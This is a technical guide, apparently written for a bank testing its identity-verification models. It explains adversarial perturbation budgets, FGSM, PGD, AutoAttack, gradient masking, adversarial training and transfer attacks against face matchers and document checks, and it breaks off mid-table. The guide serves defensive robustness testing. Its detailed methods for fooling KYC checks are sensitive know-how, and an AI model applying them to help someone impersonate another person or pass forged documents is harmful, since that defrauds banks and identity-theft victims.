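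Viewers in other studies have tolerated larger perturbations. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. But *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) treated 16/255 as imperceptible, based on a majority vote by six US election-security experts who looked at physical examples.

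These studies differ in their images, attacks and instructions to viewers, so they can't establish a single ε below which changes to faces or documents are invisible. In the face and bird surveys, participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for the changes. A bank employee with a queue of applications would probably notice less, unless the bank had trained her to look for this kind of noise.

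### When nobody looks at the image

An attacker may not need the perturbation to be invisible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an altered image that people could not tell from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers only want to see the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Subtle changes may help attackers, for example by delaying detection, but attackers can usually succeed without them.

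Gilmer and colleagues describe several looser limits on an attacker. He may have to preserve the content of a given image, produce something that doesn't look suspicious, or include certain content in an image of his own. Sometimes he has no limit. In their face recognition example, an intruder needs a disguise that looks like a real face if guards watch the entrance, but he can wear whatever fools the camera if there are no guards.

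The same reasoning applies to account opening. If software alone decides on a selfie, visible noise doesn't hurt the attacker unless another automated check rejects it. If an employee reviews the selfie, it has to look like an ordinary photo, but she has no unaltered version to compare it with, so she might attribute slight graininess to a cheap phone camera. A forged licence must still show the name and portrait that the fraudster wants the bank to accept.

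When no person views the image, the attacker is not limited to perturbations of 8/255. A high success rate at 8/255 still shows that the bank's system is vulnerable, because an attacker with more freedom can do everything that a restricted attacker can. A low success rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because the attacker could try 30/255, change the background completely, or submit unaltered photos until the matcher makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this last option the test set attack, and point out that a defence which lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes it easier.

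The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to how noticeable it is to people. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but changes many colour values by a large amount. An attack that altered only the backgrounds of handwritten digits reduced the accuracy of a leading defence to zero, although every digit remained legible. The defence's developers had trained it to resist changes within an L-infinity budget, which the attack far exceeded.

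The case for keeping a fixed norm is that two testers who use the same ε on the same images can compare two matchers, or two versions of one matcher, without arguing about what looks suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear numerical rules helped researchers build on one another's work. They say that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small-norm attacks as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped the solutions would carry over to other attacks, but that so far they had not.

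A small budget also ensures that the tester knows whether the matcher should accept the altered selfie. With no limit on ε, an attacker could replace his selfie with a photograph of the victim, and the matcher would be correct to accept it. That is a serious fraud, but other controls have to stop it. An impersonation test measures the matcher's errors only if the altered selfie still shows the attacker, so the tester has a reason to limit ε even when nobody will look at the image.

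The need for comparable results does not justify testing at only one value of ε. Redgrave and Czajka tested several training methods at four budgets, using attacks with full access to the models. On CIFAR-10, one large network trained with their method kept 81.3% accuracy at 1/255, against 80.1% for the same network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. At 8/255, their network was less accurate, with 36.5% against 45.5%. A bank that tested only at 8/255 would choose the network trained with Mądry's method, even though Redgrave and Czajka's might suit it better if its main concern were barely visible changes.

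Testing at only one large budget can also hide differences between weak systems. In the same experiments, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91.7% on unaltered images to 39.2% at 1/255 and zero at 8/255. Two undefended networks might perform equally badly at 8/255 even if one was much more accurate under tiny changes.

By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detection software recognised almost all the altered images, and detection seemed to become easier as resolution increased. If a bank runs such a detector, smaller changes may be more dangerous. But Kurakin and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a detector can design an image to fool both it and the classifier, so easy detection today is a weak reason to leave larger budgets out of a test.

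### Setting the budget for a test

The tester should start with the conventional value used in the results the bank wants to compare with. For Tarnbrook that is 8/255, while a comparison with published ImageNet results would call for 4/255. Two results with the same budget are comparable only if the image size, pixel scale, attacker's access and success threshold also match.

The next step is to test the matcher on the unaltered images and at perturbation budgets (ε) of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. This sweep shows how quickly the matcher deteriorates as ε increases, and it may reveal that a supplier has trained it against one budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value, and recommends varying ε during training.

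Tarnbrook's permission covers 501,500 attack calls. At 1,003 calls per pair for the two attackers together, that is enough to test 500 pairs at one budget or 100 pairs at each of five budgets. Testing fewer pairs makes the results less precise. A measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 pairs and about 10 with 100. Tarnbrook's threat model lists only 8/255, so the bank and the supplier would have to agree to adding other budgets before the test.

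Testing the smallest budget first saves some of those calls. An image that succeeds at 2/255 is also within the budget at 4/255, so the tester can count it as a success at every larger value and continue only with the remaining pairs. The reported success rate should therefore never fall as ε rises. If it falls when each budget is run separately, the attack has probably got stuck, and the tester should fix it before drawing conclusions about the matcher.

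The upper limit on the perturbation budget needs evidence from the actual images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) offers two possible limits for CIFAR-10. Above 16 levels, people would see the change, and above 30, they would no longer recognise the object. A bank needs to set both limits using its own images, because a selfie contains far more detail than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

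Image-quality measures are an easy first check. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacked models that answer questions about pictures, uses them well. It reports the largest change in the saved results, exactly 8/255 for every model and dataset, and compares the altered images with harmless edits. On LPIPS, a measure of how differently a neural network responds to two images, the attack scored 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim it is invisible, because close inspection revealed it in a minority of images.

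Such scores can rule out images with obvious damage, but the face study found that SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, closely tracked the L2 norm and predicted what people noticed no better than the norm did. The last check should therefore use people, preferably the bank's own reviewers working at their normal speed. They should see altered and unaltered selfies in random order, without the originals beside them, and decide which they would refer for investigation. A separate group should compare each altered selfie with another photo of the same volunteer and say whether both show the same person.

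Suppose Tarnbrook's reviewers refer 6 of 100 unaltered selfies, 8 of 100 at 8/255 and 31 of 100 at 16/255. The bank could then set 8/255 as the upper limit for attacks that have to get past a reviewer. If some applications go through without review, the results at 16/255 would still belong in the report, provided that the second group could still recognise the volunteers. If the group could recognise them easily, the tester has a reason to try budgets above 16/255 for those applications, since neither a reviewer nor an unrecognisable face would stop an attacker at 16/255.

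## FGSM and PGD on a model the tester holds

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 37,632 values in a face crop can take up to 17 different levels, so nobody can try every combination. A tester who holds a copy of the model, as the supplier does, can use it to calculate which changes will increase its error the most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many.

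FGSM and PGD both need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The backpropagation algorithm calculates all 37,632 rates in a single backward pass through the network.

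### One step with FGSM

Let L(x) be the loss on image x and g its gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so he can choose the values one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. In both cases the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation and the resulting increase in the loss are therefore

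δ = ε · sign(g)

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. This perturbation is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues named FGSM.

Suppose a model takes three pixel values, multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8, and adds the results. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, FGSM raises the total by increasing the first and third values by ε and lowering the second by ε. The total rises by 0.0314 × (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 0.078. Increasing all three values by ε would add only 0.003, because the negative weight cancels most of the gain.

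A shift of 0.078 will rarely change a decision. Suppose the total is a document check's raw score, which a logistic function converts into the probability that a licence is genuine. A forgery with a raw score of −1 has a probability of 27%, and the shift raises it to 28%. But with 37,632 values and an average absolute weight of 0.001, the same formula gives a shift of 0.0314 × 37,632 × 0.001 = 1.18. This raises the probability to over 54%, so a check with a cut-off of 50% accepts the forgery. The shift is larger because there are over 12,000 times as many weights as in the three-value model, while the average weight is only about 800 times smaller.

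For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation, apart from small corrections for pixel values already near 0 or 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so ε‖g‖₁ is only an estimate. Many networks are piecewise linear, with each piece covering a small region of possible images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The paper presents this as evidence against Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples. Testers also have reason to distrust a single large step, since a change that raises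 the loss at first may lower it again before reaching ε.

### Many small steps with PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Random start: add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, keeping the result between 0 and 1.
2. Gradient: calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Step: move each value by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
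4. Projection: move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget.
5. Clipping: move any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 1 down to 1.
6. Stopping rule: repeat steps 2 to 5 until the model makes the intended error or the attack reaches its maximum number of steps.
7. Restart: if the attack has failed, begin again from a new random start, up to a fixed number of times.

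Mądry and colleagues write steps 2 to 5 as a single update, in which Π stands for the projection and clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Suppose a pixel value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. PGD's random start puts the pixel at 125. Two upward steps take it to 127 and then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient now points the other way, the next step takes the value to 126. FGSM cannot make that correction because it uses only the gradient at the original image.

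The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. Ten steps of half a level can move a value by only 5 levels, so the attack might not use all of an 8-level budget. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels for a budget of 8, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. The tester should also round the final image to whole levels and check that it still fools the model.

FGSM needs one gradient calculation per image, while PGD needs one for every step of every restart. The table compares their results against two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks.

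| Images and budget | Attack | Gradient calculations per image | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | Up to 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ε = 8/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

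On CIFAR-10, a tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. FGSM is still a useful first test. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, and there is little need to try a stronger attack on a model that fails so badly. FGSM images can also transfer to other models better than PGD images.

High accuracy against FGSM is only weak evidence that a model is robust. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested a defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That cannot have been the robust accuracy, because an attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey square.

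Mądry and colleagues also argued that PGD is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starts, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better solutions, but acknowledged that isolated better solutions might exist. Later tests showed that PGD can fail badly when the loss or the step size doesn't suit the model.

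### The loss for a face matcher

For an ordinary classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 2.30 when p is 10%. An attacker who wants any wrong answer increases this loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead calculate the loss as if that answer were correct and reduce it.

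Against a face matcher, the attacker works with the similarity score s instead. Let x be his selfie, v the portrait on the stolen licence and x′ another photo of himself:

Impersonation: L(x + δ) = s(x + δ, v)

Dodging: L(x + δ) = −s(x + δ, x′)

FGSM and PGD then work as before, and PGD stops when the score crosses the decision threshold. Attacking the squared distance, 2 − 2s, gives the same gradient signs.

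FGSM's formula gives a rough estimate of how sensitive a matcher must be for an attack to work. At Tarnbrook's threshold of 0.40, an attack on two strangers who score 0.15 has to add 0.25. With ε = 8/255, this requires a gradient with an L1 norm of about 8, an average of 0.0002 for each of the 37,632 values. The attack could therefore succeed even if changing one value from black to full brightness moved the score by only 0.0002 on average.

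If the budget applies to the selfie file, the tester has to calculate the gradient through the matcher's resizing and cropping as well as its network. The face detector may be hard to include in this calculation, so the tester can fix the crop at its position in the unaltered selfie while the attack runs. The tester should then run the finished file through the whole system, because the altered pixels might move the crop.

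In a dodging attack, FGSM does nothing if the tester compares a photo with an exact copy of itself, because the similarity is already at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. Using two different photos avoids this, and so does PGD's random start.

### Why the model's owner should run these attacks

FGSM and PGD use backpropagation to calculate gradients, which requires the network's weights and intermediate activations. An API returns neither, so these attacks cannot run on it directly. An outsider has to calculate gradients on a surrogate model or estimate them from many calls to the target model.

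The owner should run both attacks anyway, because the budget permits the same altered images whatever the attacker knows about the model. Any image a black-box attacker can use to fool the matcher at 8/255 is also available to a white-box attacker. No attacker can therefore push accuracy below the robust accuracy at that budget, and a strong white-box attack usually estimates robust accuracy best.

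Experiments by Mądry and colleagues show that a black-box test can make a network look much more robust than it is. Seven steps of PGD on their CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the images, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. A tester who had only that last copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune to the attack.

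A white-box attack can also miss images that a black-box attack finds, so its result is a reliable limit only if the attack is strong enough. Tarnbrook could ask its supplier to run PGD on the same 500 pairs and return the result for each pair. The bank would then count a pair as vulnerable if either the supplier's attack or the API test succeeded. The supplier's gradient calculations would not use any of the 501,500 permitted API calls.

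### Gradient masking

If the API test succeeded on 20% of pairs and the supplier's PGD on only 5%, the cause might be gradient masking, where the matcher's gradients give an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. PGD then fails and the matcher looks robust, but an attack that doesn't use those gradients may still succeed.

The scale of a model's outputs alone can cause masking. A classifier calculates a raw score, or logit, for each answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Croce and Hein explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that when the probability of the correct answer is almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero.

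Suppose a document check's two logits differ by 5, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better without changing any decisions.

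Rounding steps in the image processing can have a similar effect, because their output stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. One remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real operation when running the model but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Randomness can also hinder an attack, because the gradient from one run may not suit the next. RobustBench generally excludes defences with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Croce and colleagues say these defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, although some come with a mathematical guarantee.

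*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing framework that screens models for gradient masking before the main evaluation. One check compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between them. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, because both attacks may be weak.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack because testers were choosing poor settings for PGD and overestimating robustness. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model:

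- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The standard version aims at nine wrong answers in turn.
- **FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also for nine target answers.
- **Square Attack**, a random search, uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking does not stop it. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

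The first three each run for 100 steps at a time. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and checks its progress at fixed points. With 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best result has not improved at the current step size, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

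The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the numerator and denominator of the DLR loss equally, so the loss stays the same. Across 43 models, average accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. Replacing a well-tuned PGD with APGD while keeping cross-entropy changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more than the automatic step size, at least when PGD was already well tuned.

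Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

The standard version of AutoAttack will not run on most KYC models without changes. Its DLR loss needs a third-highest logit, which a document check with two answers doesn't have, and a face matcher has no logits for identities. For the document check, the tester can use the difference between the two logits, which doesn't shrink to zero as the model becomes more confident. For the face matcher, the tester can run APGD and the Square Attack on the similarity score. If the supplier converts that score into a confidence percentage, the attack should use the original score, because the conversion could flatten the gradient. A report on either model should describe these changes rather than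 just name AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, and RobustBench lists lower figures when someone finds a better attack on a particular model. One network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers added images calculated with APGD on the model it was based on. Another network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran the Square Attack with 30 restarts.

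### Adversarial training

A supplier whose matcher fails these tests can train it on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues describe this adversarial training as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds, approximately, the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on those perturbed images. For each batch, the developer runs PGD on the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images. With seven steps of PGD, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

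Training with PGD does not guarantee that the network resists every attack within the budget, because PGD only approximates the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations. If that maximum were low, no attack within the budget could succeed.

Using FGSM for the inner step takes less computation, but it may not work at large perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

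Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, even when it works. The larger CIFAR-10 network used by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 for ImageNet at 4/255.

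Those figures do not convert into error rates for a face matcher, which does a different task. But NIST allows a false non-match rate of only 1 in 100, so even a small loss of accuracy could put a matcher over the limit. A supplier that offers an adversarially trained version should report false non-match rates for both that version and the ordinary one, with their thresholds set to give the same false match rate.

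### Current RobustBench scores

The table gives the leading RobustBench results, with an ordinary network for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures are from the RobustBench ranking as of April 2026, and Bunzel reported the ImageNet figures in July 2026.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
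| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Not reported |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It scores highest on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, so Bunzel names it the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because APGD with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench reports that MeanSparse's accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet figure of 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so a similar attack might lower it too.

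The leading models date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer ones on RobustBench. Researchers may have built better models without submitting them, so the scores may not represent the limit of current methods.

The best CIFAR-10 model on the list misclassifies more than a quarter of the images at 8/255, and the ordinary network misclassifies all of them. If a supplier reports high robust accuracy at that budget for a model it has done nothing to protect, the bank should ask which attacks the supplier ran and whether it checked for gradient masking.

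## Transfer attacks from a surrogate to the API

Tarnbrook's applicant has three calls per pair and learns only whether he passed. He can't calculate the matcher's gradients, and three answers are too few to improve an image by trial and error. His best option is a transfer attack, which he computes on a surrogate such as a published face model. The attack's success depends largely on how similar the surrogate is to the matcher.

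### Why one model's perturbation can fool another

Suppose the attacker runs FGSM on a surrogate with gradient g, and the target model's gradient on the same image is h. The perturbation is ε · sign(g), so the target's loss changes by roughly

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ)) = ε‖h‖₁(2p − 1)

where p is the share of ‖h‖₁ that comes from pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. If p is 100%, the attack is as strong as FGSM on the target itself. If p is 50%, the gains and losses cancel.

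In the earlier document-check example, FGSM shifted a forgery's raw score by 1.18, enough for the check to accept it. If p is 60% for the surrogate, the shift is only 0.24. This raises the check's estimated probability that the document is genuine to 32%, so the check still rejects it.

The formula shows that transfer improves when the two gradients agree and when the target's gradient is large. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite research by Demontis and colleagues that identified both factors and a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If the surrogate's loss changes erratically between nearby images, the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

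Researchers disagree about why an attack built on one network can also fool another that was trained separately. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories. One is that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes an image across one network's boundary often pushes it across another's. A related theory is that adversarial images fill large, connected regions, which partly overlap between two networks. Cox and Bunzel cite a 2017 estimate that these regions extend in about 25 independent directions.

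Another theory is that attacks transfer because two networks trained on similar photos may both learn patterns that are invisible to people but reliably accompany a particular label in those photos. A perturbation that imitates such a pattern can fool both networks.

These theories are compatible, but much of the evidence for them comes from easy targets. Djilani and colleagues point out that the original experiments often used large budgets, small networks or models with no defence. The experiments on gradient similarity, for example, used undefended classifiers of handwritten digits.

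Yang and colleagues found that leading face recognition models rely on different parts of the same face, whereas ordinary image classifiers generally rely on similar regions of a picture. A perturbation that mainly alters the eyes may therefore have little effect on a matcher that relies more on the nose.

### Methods that improve transfer

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares making a perturbation to training a network. The attacker optimises the perturbation on the surrogate and then tests it on a different model. Like a network that has memorised its training data, the perturbation can overfit, so that it fools the surrogate but no other model. Most improvements to transfer attacks are designed to prevent this.

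Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. At every step, the attack updates a running total m and moves the image in the direction of its sign:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁

x ← Π(x + α · sign(m))

The number μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and it is often 1. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, 0.2 and then −0.1 over three steps. PGD would step up twice and then down. With μ = 1, the total after the third step is 0.4, so the momentum attack steps up again. A direction that persists over many steps is less likely to be specific to one surrogate.

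Other methods also use gradients from nearby images. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the gradients around the image from the previous step, and flatness methods search for a perturbation that still works when the image changes slightly. The attack by Zhang and colleagues samples 20 random points around the image at each of ten steps and calculates four gradients at each point, for a total of 800 gradient calculations per image, compared with ten for a basic momentum attack.

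The extra computing time made the attack more successful. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it fooled six other convolutional networks on 87.7% to 95.4% of images, compared with 56.3% to 67.6% for a rival method that improves only the momentum. Against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a very different architecture, the attack succeeded on only 56.7% of images and the rival method on 20.4%.

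Input transformations change the picture before each gradient calculation. The attack might resize and pad it at random, darken it, or mix in a little of another image. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on how the surrogate processes one picture. A variant that needs less computation blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the picture.

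Yang and colleagues designed a version for faces, called landmark-guided cutout. At each step, it covers four 7×7-pixel squares centred on randomly chosen facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and nose, so the attack has to find changes that work without the covered areas. The squares hide at most 1.6% of a 112×112 crop, but the method still transferred better than FGSM and the iterative attacks that Yang's team compared it with.

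An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. For impersonation, the attacker can maximise the average similarity score across K face models:

L(x + δ) = (s₁(x + δ, v) + … + s_K(x + δ, v)) / K

A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one model contributes little to this average. The models have different decision thresholds, so the tester should also check each one for failures that the average doesn't show.

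With an intermediate-feature loss, the attacker alters the selfie so that its signals in an earlier layer of the network, rather than the final output, resemble those of the victim's photo. Attackers hope that different networks have more in common in their earlier layers than in their final ones. An ordinary attack on a face matcher is already somewhat similar, because the face template it targets is a set of features rather than a list of class scores.

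The attacker can also turn one surrogate into a varied group of models without training each from scratch. Ghost networks are slightly different copies of the surrogate, made by altering the shortcuts between its layers. LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and saves the versions produced along the way.

A transfer attack should continue after it fools the surrogate, unlike the PGD procedure in the previous section, because an image that barely crosses the surrogate's threshold may fail on the target. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that images transferred better when the surrogate gave the wrong answer a much higher probability than the next most likely one. The gap between raw logits, which many researchers had used instead, did not reliably predict success. For a face matcher, this means raising the similarity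 score until the attack runs out of steps.

### Mao et al.'s test of four cloud platforms

Mao and colleagues ran the main field experiment on transfer attacks, sending altered images to the image-recognition APIs of Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). The platforms' models have probably changed since 2022, so the results may not apply to the current ones, but they show how far laboratory findings carry over to systems whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know.

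The researchers studied two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. They combined nine attacks with surrogates of different architectures, depths and training methods, which gave 180 settings. For each task, they applied every setting to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images.

The perturbation budget was 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 25.5/255, more than three times Tarnbrook's 8/255. Mao and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and acknowledge that this budget leaves some mildly visible noise.

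Cloud platforms return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's. The researchers therefore listed the acceptable labels for each object and counted an image as misclassified if none of them scored above a cut-off. The cut-off was 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which generally give lower scores.

| Platform | Average misclassification rate | Average rate of returning the surrogate's wrong label | Misclassification with random-sign noise |
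|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The two columns average over all the settings with ResNet surrogates, so they show the average result for an attacker who picks a method at random. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the platforms, because the results depend on the chosen classes, the lists of acceptable labels and the cut-offs. Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate but returned the surrogate's wrong label more than three times as often as Baidu. The misclassification rate also includes photographs that a platform would have got wrong without any attack.

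The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of surrogate. The baseline attack adds one universal perturbation to every image. FGSM raised the misclassification rate by 7.3 percentage points over this baseline, while PGD raised it by only 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers ran PGD for ten steps without a random start, so better settings might have helped. Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation did worst, at about 5 points below the baseline.

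Mao and colleagues traced much of this pattern to the L2 norm. All the attacks with a budget reached the same L-infinity limit, but FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, while PGD can move a value up and then back down. The correlation between an attack's L2 norm and its misclassification rate was above 0.8. For the L-infinity norm, the correlation was at most 0.41, and it almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for the L2 norm.

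To test whether a larger L2 norm helps by itself, they changed every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random, which gives the largest L2 norm the budget allows. They repeated this up to 1,000 times per image, until the noise fooled the surrogate. Although this method used no gradients, its images fooled every platform more often than the average attack did (last column of the table).

At 25.5/255, the noise may damage a photograph enough to cause errors by itself, and the study doesn't compare the selected noise with noise untested on the surrogate. A tester should include random-sign noise at the same ε as a control. If 15% of selfies pass with random noise and 17% with a transfer attack, the surrogate's gradients have added little.

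PGD was more effective on the face task than on the object task. Google had no gender classifier, so the researchers tested only the other three platforms. Average misclassification ranged from 2.8% to 8.2% for female faces and from 3.6% to 11.7% for male faces. FGSM was again the best attack, adding 9.2 and 7.0 points to the baseline, while PGD added 5.6 and 4.7 points. The advice to try FGSM first therefore holds for both tasks, but the finding that PGD is hardly worth running holds only for objects. Neither task tested a face matcher, which has to compare two photos.

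### When the target has had adversarial training

Djilani and colleagues tested transfer attacks under stricter conditions, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 ImageNet images. Their targets included adversarially trained networks. In their main example, the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% on an ordinary network to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one. When both networks had the same design, ResNet50, the rates were similar, at 90.11% and 2.92%.

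More computing time did little to close the gap. Djilani and colleagues ran nine attacks with five times as many steps, which raised their success rates by up to 10 percentage points against the ordinary network but by no more than about 3 against the adversarially trained one.

The 2.92% also greatly understates the network's vulnerability. With white-box access, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images against the same ResNet50 at the same budget. A tester who relied on LGV would have missed more than nine in ten of AutoAttack's successes.

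Djilani and colleagues recovered some of that difference by repeating the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. This raised success against adversarially trained targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points, but lowered it against an ordinary target by an average of 35.19 points. The table shows three of the attacks. BASES is an ensemble attack that also uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate.

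| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | With adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost networks | Ordinary ResNet50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
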